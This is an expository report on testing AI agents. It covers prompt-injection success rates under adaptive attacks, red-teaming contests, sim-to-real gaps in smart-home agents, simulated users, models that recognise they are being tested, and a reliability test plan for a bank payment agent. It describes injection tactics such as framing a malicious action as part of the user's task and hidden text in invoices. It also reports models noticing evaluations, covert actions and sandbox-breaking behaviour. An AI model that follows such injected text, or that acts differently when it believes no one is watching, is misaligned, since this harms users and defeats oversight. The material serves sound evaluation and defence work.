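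Two of the defenses show why results from a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Some attacks presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request offers little protection against these attacks, because the model treats the malicious action as part of fulfilling it.

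Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defense cannot be considered robust if any adaptive attack of this kind defeats it. They assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, so their results show that an attack exists but not how much a real attacker would have to spend to find it. A defense that fails this test may still be worth using. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in a Google DeepMind email test succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. Gemini 2.5 was still easy to defeat, but attackers would need more attempts.

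Whether raising an attacker's costs protects users depends largely on whether the attacker can reuse a successful text. An expensive search may not be worthwhile if the text works on only one person's agent, but the cost per victim becomes very small if it works on thousands. CAISI successfully moved attacks from one AgentDojo setting to three others, which suggests that reuse is a serious concern.

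### Red-teaming competitions

Public competitions give developers more attack ideas than their own staff could produce. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge on the security company Gray Swan's platform that paid participants for making agents break their rules. In one example, a participant posing as a user got an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

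CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyzes a Gray Swan contest on indirect injection. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models that used tools, wrote code or operated computers, and every model failed at least once.

With this many attempts, finding at least one failure in every model is a weak basis for comparing them. If participants divided their attempts evenly, each model faced about 19,000. A model that failed on average once in 10,000 independent attempts would have an 85% chance of failing at least once in 19,000. The number of successful attacks is more informative. It differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure.

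After the contest, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models. Some worked across many models and scenarios, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had worked on the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones, but the reverse was not true. Testing a new model with attacks that worked on last year's models may therefore make it look much more secure than it is.

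Gray Swan has kept the attacks up to date by repeating its injection contests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held one in late 2025 and several more between January and August 2026. Participants try to cause harm that is hard to reverse, such as leaking private data, destroying files or transferring money.

### Scores for recent models

Gray Swan also tests models itself and publishes the results in a tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives results from December 2026. The table compares them with results from the July system card for Opus 5 and from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes.

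| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card | 15 | 20.0% |
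| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 1 | 3.8% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why a score should be reported with the number of attempts. On the same benchmark with 15 attempts each, attackers were ten times as successful against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. A reader who compared only GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.8% on OpenAI's tests with Opus 5's 2.0% might think the models were similar.

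Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% and Opus 5's 2.0% are too close to rank the two models, especially since the tests may have used different scenarios. The Gemini 4 models rank first in the tracker, with Claude models close behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since those in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, Cross gives OpenAI's robustness scores as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. About 2.9% of the indirect attacks therefore got through, but this figure alone does not show how well the model would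 withstand a persistent attacker.

Scores can also vary with the kind of work. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed, but 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface. The difference persists in Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer, cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of that model's remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use.

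### Finding the stage where an attack stops

An injection succeeds only if the agent reads the planted text, adopts the attacker's goal and calls a tool to pursue it, and no safeguard stops the action. A stage-wise profile can show at which of these steps an attack failed. The table shows results for two invented agents, each tested 1,000 times.

| Stage | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the planted text | 900/1,000 (90%) | 100/1,000 (10%) |
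| Adopts the attacker's goal, having read the text | 20/900 (2%) | 50/100 (50%) |
| Calls the tool, having adopted the goal | 16/20 (80%) | 40/50 (80%) |
| Gets past the safeguards, having called the tool | 10/16 (63%) | 10/40 (25%) |
| Attack succeeds | 10/1,000 (1%) | 10/1,000 (1%) |

Both agents have an attack success rate of 1%, but Agent B follows the planted text half the time when it reads that text. Agent B looks secure because it rarely opens the email containing the text. If a new task made Agent B read the text as often as Agent A does, and the other rates stayed the same, attacks would succeed 9% of the time.

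Testers can use software logs to check whether the planted text reached the model and which tools the model called. They will find it harder to tell when the model adopted the attacker's goal, because it may act on the goal without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If testers cannot identify this stage reliably, they can combine it with the tool-call stage and report how often the agent tried to carry out the attack after reading the text.

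A low rate at the tool stage may also reflect a lack of skill. The ransom attack in CAISI's test required the agent to find the largest files, send them, delete several things and write a message. An agent that adopted this goal might fail because the task was too complicated, and a more capable successor might finish it. AgentDojo also gives agents an attacker's goal as an ordinary request, which helps separate lack of skill from resistance.

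Anthropic's tests of a browser agent based on Opus 4.5 show how much protection safeguards can add. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic calculated the success rate only among attacks that the agent encountered, so the rate excludes attacks that failed at the reading stage. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. If the attacks were equally strong in both cases, the safeguards stopped more than 80% of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

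Safeguards can help less when an attacker tries repeatedly. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time and a safeguard reduces this to 1%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.4% to 63%. In the tests of Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the rate of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a much smaller improvement than in the browser test.

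Safeguards can also stop legitimate work. One that blocked every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero, but the agent would be useless. *StepGuard* (2026) places a second model in front of the tools to check each action, and measures both attack success and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes. It uses AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some instructions from third parties are helpful. An agent that ignored all instructions in outside text might resist the attacks in AgentDyn but fail to complete the user's tasks.

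### How much reassurance a low score gives

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure success in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. Nobody knows how often attackers will target a particular agent or how skilled they will be, so a success rate per attack cannot be converted into breaches per month.

The strength of the attacks also limits what a test can show. The original AgentDojo paper acknowledges that its attacks and defenses were relatively simple and that it covered only agents that process text. CAISI's increase in the attack success rate from 11% to 81% shows how much weak attacks could understate the risk.

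Gray Swan's tracker provides some evidence that its attacks are strong, since 94.3% succeeded within 15 attempts against the weakest model. Like the positive control that Kaur recommends, this result shows that the test can find a weakness when there is one. But testers may learn little about a strong model from attacks that beat a weak one, as the competition showed. A better control for Gemini 4 would be a slightly less secure version of the same model, tested against attackers who have had time to adapt to it.

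The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is good evidence that the agent resists the methods Anthropic tried. But the scenarios were not a random sample of real attacks, so the zero-failure formula can't bound how often real attacks would succeed.

Testing models in more realistic applications can reveal further weaknesses. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate for the same model contradicts this claim, but both results show that attackers can still defeat one of the most secure models.

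A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that recognizes an artificial inbox might ignore a planted instruction that it would follow in a real inbox.

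Testing the products that people use reduces this problem. Gray Swan has organized a three-week bug bounty that pays people for reporting indirect injection weaknesses in production agents. Participants attack the model together with its scaffold and safeguards, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

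## Smart-home agents in simulation and in a real home

A smart-home agent turns a request such as "I'm leaving, switch everything off" into commands for lamps, heaters and other devices. Developers usually test such agents in a simulator, where a program checks whether each device has reached the right state. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same commands in a real home and measured the false clearance rate, the share of simulator passes that failed in the home. The rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on what was checked and when.

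### The home and the tests

The real home had smart lamps and battery-powered door sensors connected to Home Assistant, a program that controls devices from many manufacturers. The main simulator was SimuHome (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which models 17 types of device and updates the simulated home every tenth of a second.

Zhan and colleagues tested four arrangements: a single lamp, several lamps, a door sensor that triggers a lamp, and a command to one device while they watched another device's reported state. The calibration runs included 586 trials over nine sessions, four using Home Assistant with virtual devices and five using the physical ones. Most trials followed a fixed list of commands, so differences between the simulator and the home did not come from variation in an agent's choices.

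A camera independently recorded whether a lamp was lit. Before each session, the lamp's "on" and "off" images had to differ in brightness by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. If the camera failed this check, the researchers recorded no verdict. Two early sessions failed, one because of dusk and the other because of midday sun.

The table shows results for the single-lamp trials, all of which SimuHome passed, and for a live agent based on a DeepSeek model.

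| Check | What counts as a pass | False clearances, fixed commands | False clearances, live agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The software shows the new state as soon as the command returns | 240/240 (100%) | 32/32 (100%) |
| Reported state | The software shows the new state after a chosen delay | 20/240 (8%) | 4/32 (13%) |
| Visible effect | The camera shows the new state after a chosen delay | 42/240 (18%) | 12/32 (38%) |
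| Settled state | The lamp is in the right state once it has had time to change | 0/240 (0%) | 0/32 (0%) |

Every lamp eventually switched as commanded. The visible failures all occurred on commands to switch a lamp off, at delays of a quarter of a second or less. The 18% is therefore an average over the delays the researchers chose, and a test with more short delays would have given a higher figure. It does not mean that 18% of commands fail in an ordinary home.

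The researchers could not make this comparison for a second live agent, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because it took the expected actions in only 23 of 32 trials (72%), below their 80% requirement. When an agent acts differently in the simulator and the home, a difference in results is weak evidence about the simulator.

### When to check

Zhan and colleagues say false clearance happens because the simulator checks a state at one moment, while a real device takes time to act on a command and report the result. For example, a lamp can still be glowing after the software has marked it as off.

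Checking a result too early can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 50 requests that expressed a need indirectly, such as a complaint that a room felt sticky, and it succeeded on 44% of them. For some lighting requests, it chose a gradual change lasting two or three seconds, and the simulator checked the brightness before the change was complete. Waiting three seconds before checking eliminated nine of the 28 failures and raised the score to 62%.

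Seo and colleagues kept the immediate check as their standard because the users had not asked for a gradual change and because other changes in the home could affect a later reading. But few people would call a two-second fade a failure. A definition of success for a device needs a time limit, and the right limit depends on the consequences. A short delay hardly matters when someone turns off a bedroom lamp, but an agent that checks a heater too soon may tell its owner that the heater is off while it is still running.

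Waiting a few seconds does not solve every problem. When someone switched on a television without using the agent, Home Assistant continued to show it as off, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds. A door sensor recorded 85 changes over 20 cycles of opening and closing, when 40 would be expected. An agent relying on these events would count about twice as many door movements as there were.

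How a device reports its state also matters. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the audit in an office and a second home, with 200 trials in total, and found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled state. The software there changed a lamp's reported state only after the lamp confirmed the command. The cameras at these sites were too slow to capture visible effects within a second, so the results do not show that the lamps responded faster.

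### Predicting which passes will fail

SimVerity also forecasts the risk that a pass will fail in the home. It groups the calibration trials by the kind of check, the arrangement of devices, and the direction or stage of the action. For each group, the estimated risk is

risk = (failures + ½) / (passes in the earlier test + 1).

If all five simulation passes in a group failed in the home, the estimate would be 5.5/6, or 92%. If none of 30 failed, it would be 0.5/31, or 1.6%. The added constants keep a small sample from producing a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. When a group has no calibration data, the program uses a broader group.

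The researchers froze these estimates before opening the test data and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later change would be detectable. They then tested the forecasts on a physical door sensor that turned a real lamp on and off, an arrangement the calibration runs had covered only with virtual devices. The passes they were checking came from Home Assistant with virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so this part of the study tests the step from real software to real hardware.

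The 132 trials took place over three sessions in natural light and eight later sessions with the curtains controlled. The table gives the Brier score of each forecast for visible effects. The score is not subtracted from 1 here, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Natural light, 3 sessions | Controlled light, 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rate by arrangement and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
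| Local lookup of each device's delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting every pass did worst because many passes failed: 7 of 36 in natural light and 31 of 96 in controlled light. SimVerity beat the forecast based on arrangement and delay in all 11 sessions. In natural light, though, that forecast did slightly worse than always predicting the actual failure rate, which would have scored 0.157.

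Zhan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0039 for the eight later sessions, which is the chance of winning eight fair coin tosses in a row. But the sessions were less independent than coin tosses. They all took place in one home on one day, and six produced exactly the same pattern of results in their 12 trials. Counting those six as one would leave at most three distinct sessions, and the chance of winning three tosses in a row is 12.5%.

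The local lookup, which used the delays measured for each device and action, beat SimVerity in seven of the eight controlled sessions. Under stable conditions, a device's past delays predicted its later ones very well. SimVerity scored better in natural light, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their profile may work better when conditions change. But daylight is unlikely to alter how quickly a lamp responds, so some of the variation may have come from the camera's readings. For a developer who can measure the devices in a particular home, the evidence is stronger for the simple lookup.

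### Why a second simulator did not help

Testing in a second simulator is useful if the two simulators make different errors. Suppose each passed 20% of the cases that fail in a real home. If their errors were independent, both would pass 4% of those cases, but if the errors came from the same simplification, both would still pass 20%.

Zhan and colleagues compared SimuHome with another simulator, S5-HES, on 160 lamp trials with known physical results. The two simulators gave the same result in every trial that both could evaluate. For visible effects, 30 of SimuHome's 160 passes (18.75%) and 21 of S5-HES's 120 passes (17.5%) were false clearances.

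Requiring both simulators to pass a trial would therefore have lowered the false clearance rate by only 1.25 percentage points. S5-HES updates every tenth of a second and could not evaluate checks after a twentieth of a second, so it produced no result for a quarter of the trials. Leaving out the same trials would have improved SimuHome's rate by the same amount, so the gain did not come from detecting failures. Neither simulator modeled the delay that made real lamps fail, and only the camera revealed it.

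### A ladder of test environments

Several kinds of test fall between a simulator and an unsupervised home. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) orders them so that each drops an assumption the previous one relied on. The table applies this order to a smart home.

| Test environment | Assumption it removes | Smart-home example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | None, as this is the starting point | Choosing the right command for a written request |
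| Simulation | The agent's actions do not affect what it meets next | SimuHome |
| Software in the loop | The deployed software works with the agent as the simulator's version does | Home Assistant with virtual lamps |
| Hardware in the loop | Real devices respond as the model of them does | Home Assistant with real lamps |
| Supervised trial | Conditions in the test match those in real use | A household uses the agent, with limits on what it may control |
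| Monitored deployment | Conditions stay the same after release | Continuing checks for new faults and new habits |

Each step also brings new risks. In a software test, a delayed command can at worst corrupt the simulated state, but with hardware attached it can move a motor. Singh and colleagues therefore call for an emergency stop that works independently of the agent's software, because a stop command sent through the same blocked queue would arrive too late.

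The earlier tests are still needed after the later ones, because a simulator can trigger a rare software fault that may never occur in a field trial. Singh and colleagues treat a claim about deployment as only as strong as the weakest evidence it requires, so more simulated runs cannot make up for a missing measurement of a real switch. By this rule, results from Joy's simulated robot arm cannot support a claim about a physical gripper, and results from a cyber range without defenders cannot support one about a defended company.

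*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of tests for a neural network that pointed a small satellite. The network had to aim a sensor in a set direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the network on the flight processor and eight that added the satellite's control hardware.

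The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between movements, and that the software miscalculated where to point. The team corrected both problems before launch, while changes were still easy.

In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests had indicated. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, so it shows that the models were accurate but doesn't show that the team could have forecast the flight exactly. A monitoring program fitted to simulated data began to predict worse pointing about 350 seconds before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. The satellite had turned away to avoid the Sun, as intended.

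The number of tests fell sharply as they became more realistic. Even if all eight hardware tests had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 31% by the zero-failure formula. So few hardware tests are better for exposing wrong assumptions than for measuring reliability, which still depends on larger numbers of simulated runs.

### Simulated users

Even when a test uses real lamps and accurate timing, its user may be unrealistic. GPT-5 mini drafted the requests in SimuHome, and two graduate students corrected them. In tests with longer conversations, such as τ-bench, a language model often plays the user throughout.

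In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people. The participants role-played 165 airline and shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and three separate groups covered every task. The researchers then repeated the tasks with the same agent and 31 simulated users.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. Chance probably contributed to that figure, since it is the highest of many, but the models clearly behaved differently from people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once and to stay calm when something went wrong.

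*UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who provides a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the information-gathering step the task was meant to test. A stage-wise profile would give the agent a high score for identifying the customer even though it had done nothing. The end-to-end score would not reveal the problem either, because the final result could still be correct.

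The gap between simulated and real results varies, so developers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

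Telling the model to act more like a person may not be enough either. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their findings with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behavior became more human-like, but its overall human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then checking a smaller, varied set of tasks with people.

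People's judgments of success can also differ from the benchmark's scores. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. Some of these may have been benchmark errors, but a customer may also be happy with a refund that breaks the company's rules, so a developer needs both the database check and the customer's opinion.

### Agents that recognize a test

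More accurate physics can remove some of the clues that let an agent recognize a test, but the wording of a task, the names in it or the neatness of the files may still reveal it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model answered several questions about where transcripts came from, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. The probability that a model gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 0.5.

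Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differ. Both studies used direct questions, so they measure models' ability to recognize tests, not how often a model would consider unprompted whether it is being tested.

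In their work on simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 identified transcripts as tests when asked, and how often it said unprompted that it was being tested. When asked, the model labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many tests were recognizable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". Unprompted, the model wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

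An agent that recognizes a test can bias the result in either direction. It may behave unusually well if it suspects a test of its honesty, or take a harmful action if it believes its surroundings are simulated and expects no real harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to the July incident at AISI, placed several models in simulated environments. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and some runs contained both statements.

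Such doubts have led developers and evaluators to withhold conclusions. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime. The model had often stated that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of another model for a similar reason.

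### Does recognition change behavior?

A model could recognize a test without changing its behavior. To test whether recognition affects behavior, researchers change the model's belief about being tested and keep the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes several such experiments, which had mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects that differed in size and even direction between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

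These studies used different models and tasks, so their results need not contradict one another. They show that a high recognition score is not enough reason to discard a test result. A developer would need to compare the agent's behavior with and without the clues.

Clues that an environment is simulated are hard to remove. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that look after the crew of a simulated space habitat. Early versions noticed that the clock started at zero and that the astronauts had placeholder names. After the researchers used realistic dates and the names of living astronauts, and fixed other faults, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove they believed the habitat was real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated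 test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. A model can have such a signal without writing about it.

Replaying real conversations avoids many of the clues that a model is being tested. In Williams and colleagues' replays, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Agents that use tools are harder to replay because another language model has to invent the tools' responses. The researchers gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these resources, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have them, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

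A simulator's response can be convincing but wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a tool's code and the data it would act on, and asked them to predict what the data would be after the tool ran. The models were right at least 97% of the time when nothing should change. When one or two values should change, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the exact result only 22% of the time, and when three to six should change, 8.5% of the time. An agent might therefore accept a simulated bank account as real even though the simulator gets its balance wrong.

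## A test plan for agents in financial services

Before a bank tests an agent, it has to decide exactly what it wants the tests to show. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for writing this down. The form, called an Agent Reliability Profile, is a short document about one deployed agent, including its model, scaffold, tools and credentials. The proposal is a working draft from a project at MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks.

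A Profile is a claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and with stated controls. It applies only within those limits, and tests can prove each part of it false.

For a Level 1 Profile, the bank compiles the claim from its own documents and settings without running the agent. For Level 2, the bank runs its own tests on the agent, and for Level 3, an independent assessor tests it. Level 1 can reveal problems such as a policy that limits the agent to read-only access when its credential also has permission to change records. Level 2 tests would then establish what the credential can do in practice.

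### The four axes

| Axis | What the bank writes down | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A tier from T0 (only makes suggestions) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) | Approvals, handovers to a person, or safe stopping |
| Operating setting | The use case, data, customers, country and cost of failure | Whether the agent does the work correctly there and stops when a request falls outside it |
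| Actions | Permitted and prohibited actions, from twelve classes | Whether the agent attempts prohibited actions and whether software blocks them |
| Controls | Safeguards such as approval steps, spending caps and logs | Whether each safeguard works in the running system |

At T2, a person approves every important action. The tier depends on what reviewers actually do, so Hsu and colleagues would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers would also insert wrong proposals, prevent them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If an agent proposes a wrong payment in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, wrong payments still go through in 0.2% of cases. It is unknown whether reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones.

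If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent is really at T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. T3 tests measure whether it asks at the right moments and how long a person needs to take over competently. T4 tests must show that the agent can stop safely and limit damage without help.

The operating setting determines which data, tools, people and laws the tests must reproduce. Testers can also use it to find requests that the agent should refuse. For example, an agent approved for market research should refuse to handle margin calls, which are demands that an investor deposit more money.

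The action classes run roughly from harmless to hard to undo. Reading records is A1, moving funds is A9, and creating other agents is A12. A test plan ties each permitted or prohibited action to a specific operation in the agent's tools so testers can check it.

### Minimum results and run counts

Before testing starts, the bank also sets minimum results, which Hsu and colleagues call floors. An agent that misses a floor gets no Profile, however good its average. In one of their examples, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime must never try to close a case or contact a customer, and must never invent facts in a report.

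The plan has to state the number of runs and how conditions will vary. These conditions include routine and difficult tasks, requests near or beyond the agent's limits, tool failures, outdated data, conflicting instructions, slow handovers and attempts to provoke prohibited actions. Hsu and colleagues recommend more runs when results vary or mistakes are costly, but they give no numbers and list the right number as an open question.

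Without a required number of runs, a bank could make a floor of zero violations easier to pass by testing less.

Hsu and colleagues give illustrative examples but have not reported a trial of the plan on a real agent. They say the next step is to compile Profiles for real deployments. An early test could check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

### An agent that pays suppliers

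Hsu and colleagues' own payment example is an agent that investigates problem payments but may not move money. An invented agent that does pay needs stricter tests. Its claim might read:

*The agent reliably pays invoices of up to $5,000 from suppliers already on file. It works at T3 and hands larger or unclear requests to staff. It may read records, make calculations, write internal notes and send payments. It may not change a supplier's bank details, contact outsiders or alter access rights. The payment tool enforces the $5,000 limit, and a log records every tool call.*

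The next table ties some of these actions to tool operations.

| Action | Tool operation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read records (permitted) | Open an invoice or supplier record | The tool opens supplier records but not payroll |
| Move funds (permitted) | Send a payment | The tool accepts $5,000 to a supplier on file and rejects $5,000.01 |
| Change bank details (prohibited) | Edit a supplier record | The tool rejects the agent's credential |
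| Alter access rights (prohibited) | Grant a permission | The operation is missing from the agent's tools |

Testers should run the agent and also try these operations directly with its credential. If the agent never attempts an oversized payment, its runs provide no evidence that the tool would block one.

The whole task has five stages, each with its own success test, injected fault and adversarial test.

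| Stage | Success test | Injected fault | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The amount, supplier and due date match the invoice | The invoice file is cut off halfway | Hidden text in the invoice gives a different account number |
| Verify identity | The sender may request payments, and the account matches the supplier's record | The identity service times out | A look-alike email address poses as the finance director and demands an exception |
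| Check the rules | The agent correctly decides to pay, refuse or hand over | The sanctions list is a month old | A supplier splits a $9,000 invoice into two of $4,500 |
| Pay | The bank's ledger shows one payment of the right amount to the right account | The payment goes through but the confirmation is lost | Someone changes the account number on the request after the checks |
| Record | The entry matches the ledger and includes the evidence for each check | The database rejects the entry | A note on the invoice asks the agent to record an approval that nobody gave |

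The lost confirmation is a useful fault to test because the obvious response, trying again, pays the supplier twice. To pass, the agent has to look up the first payment before sending another.

The split invoice tests whether the agent applies the limit as intended, since each half is within it. If the agent catches two invoices sent together, an adaptive attacker would try sending them a week apart. As with planted instructions, testers should report how many attempts the attacker had.

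Some runs should end without a payment, which affects how testers count success. Suppose the agent should pay 800 of 1,000 test requests and refuse or hand over the other 200. It pays 760 correctly, needlessly hands 40 to staff, and pays one it should have refused. It therefore handles 959 requests correctly, or 95.9%. Its unauthorized-payment rate is 0.1% of all requests, 0.13% of its payments, or 0.5% of the requests it should not have paid. The bank must choose one of these definitions before testing.

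### What 2,995 clean runs would show

Suppose the bank wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of requests lead to an unauthorized payment. By the zero-failure formula, it needs 2,995 independent runs without an unauthorized payment, because 0.999^2,995 is just under 5%. An agent with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would still have a 26% chance of failing this test through at least one unauthorized payment.

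The plan should say in advance what the bank will do if the agent makes an unauthorized payment during the test. A test that allows one such payment needs about 4,742 runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate of unauthorized payments is below 0.1%. If the bank extends the test to that length only after seeing a failure, an agent with a rate of exactly 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing either the original or the extended test, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

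The figure also leaves out a lot:

- An agent that refuses every request would pass, so the bank needs a separate minimum for valid invoices paid.
- Paying the wrong supplier $20 counts the same as paying a criminal $5,000.
- At 2,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means two unauthorized payments a day.
- If the check on the ledger misses half of all unauthorized payments, a clean record supports a limit of only 0.2%.
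- Thirty runs of each of 100 invoices are not 3,000 independent runs.

The runs must also use requests like those the agent will receive. Failed attacks cannot count toward the 2,995 runs, and a clean record on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the agent could cope with a determined fraudster.

### The expected mix of tasks

An operational profile is the expected mix of tasks in use, with a probability for each type. An agent's reliability can vary with this mix.

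| Type of request | Unauthorized payments | Share at launch | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 0.02% | 90% | 87% |
| Foreign currency | 0.1% | 8% | 8% |
| Changed bank details | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| All requests | | 0.066% of requests | 0.125% of requests |

The agent has not changed, but it no longer meets the 0.1% limit. A random test of 2,995 requests at launch would include only about 60 with changed bank details. Sixty clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5% on these requests, so the bank should test them separately with many more runs and then weight the results by the operational profile.

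Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present a method for this called HIP-LLM. It divides tasks into broad domains and narrower types, estimates the success rate for each type, and combines them:

reliability = (share of type 1 × success rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × success rate on type 2) + …

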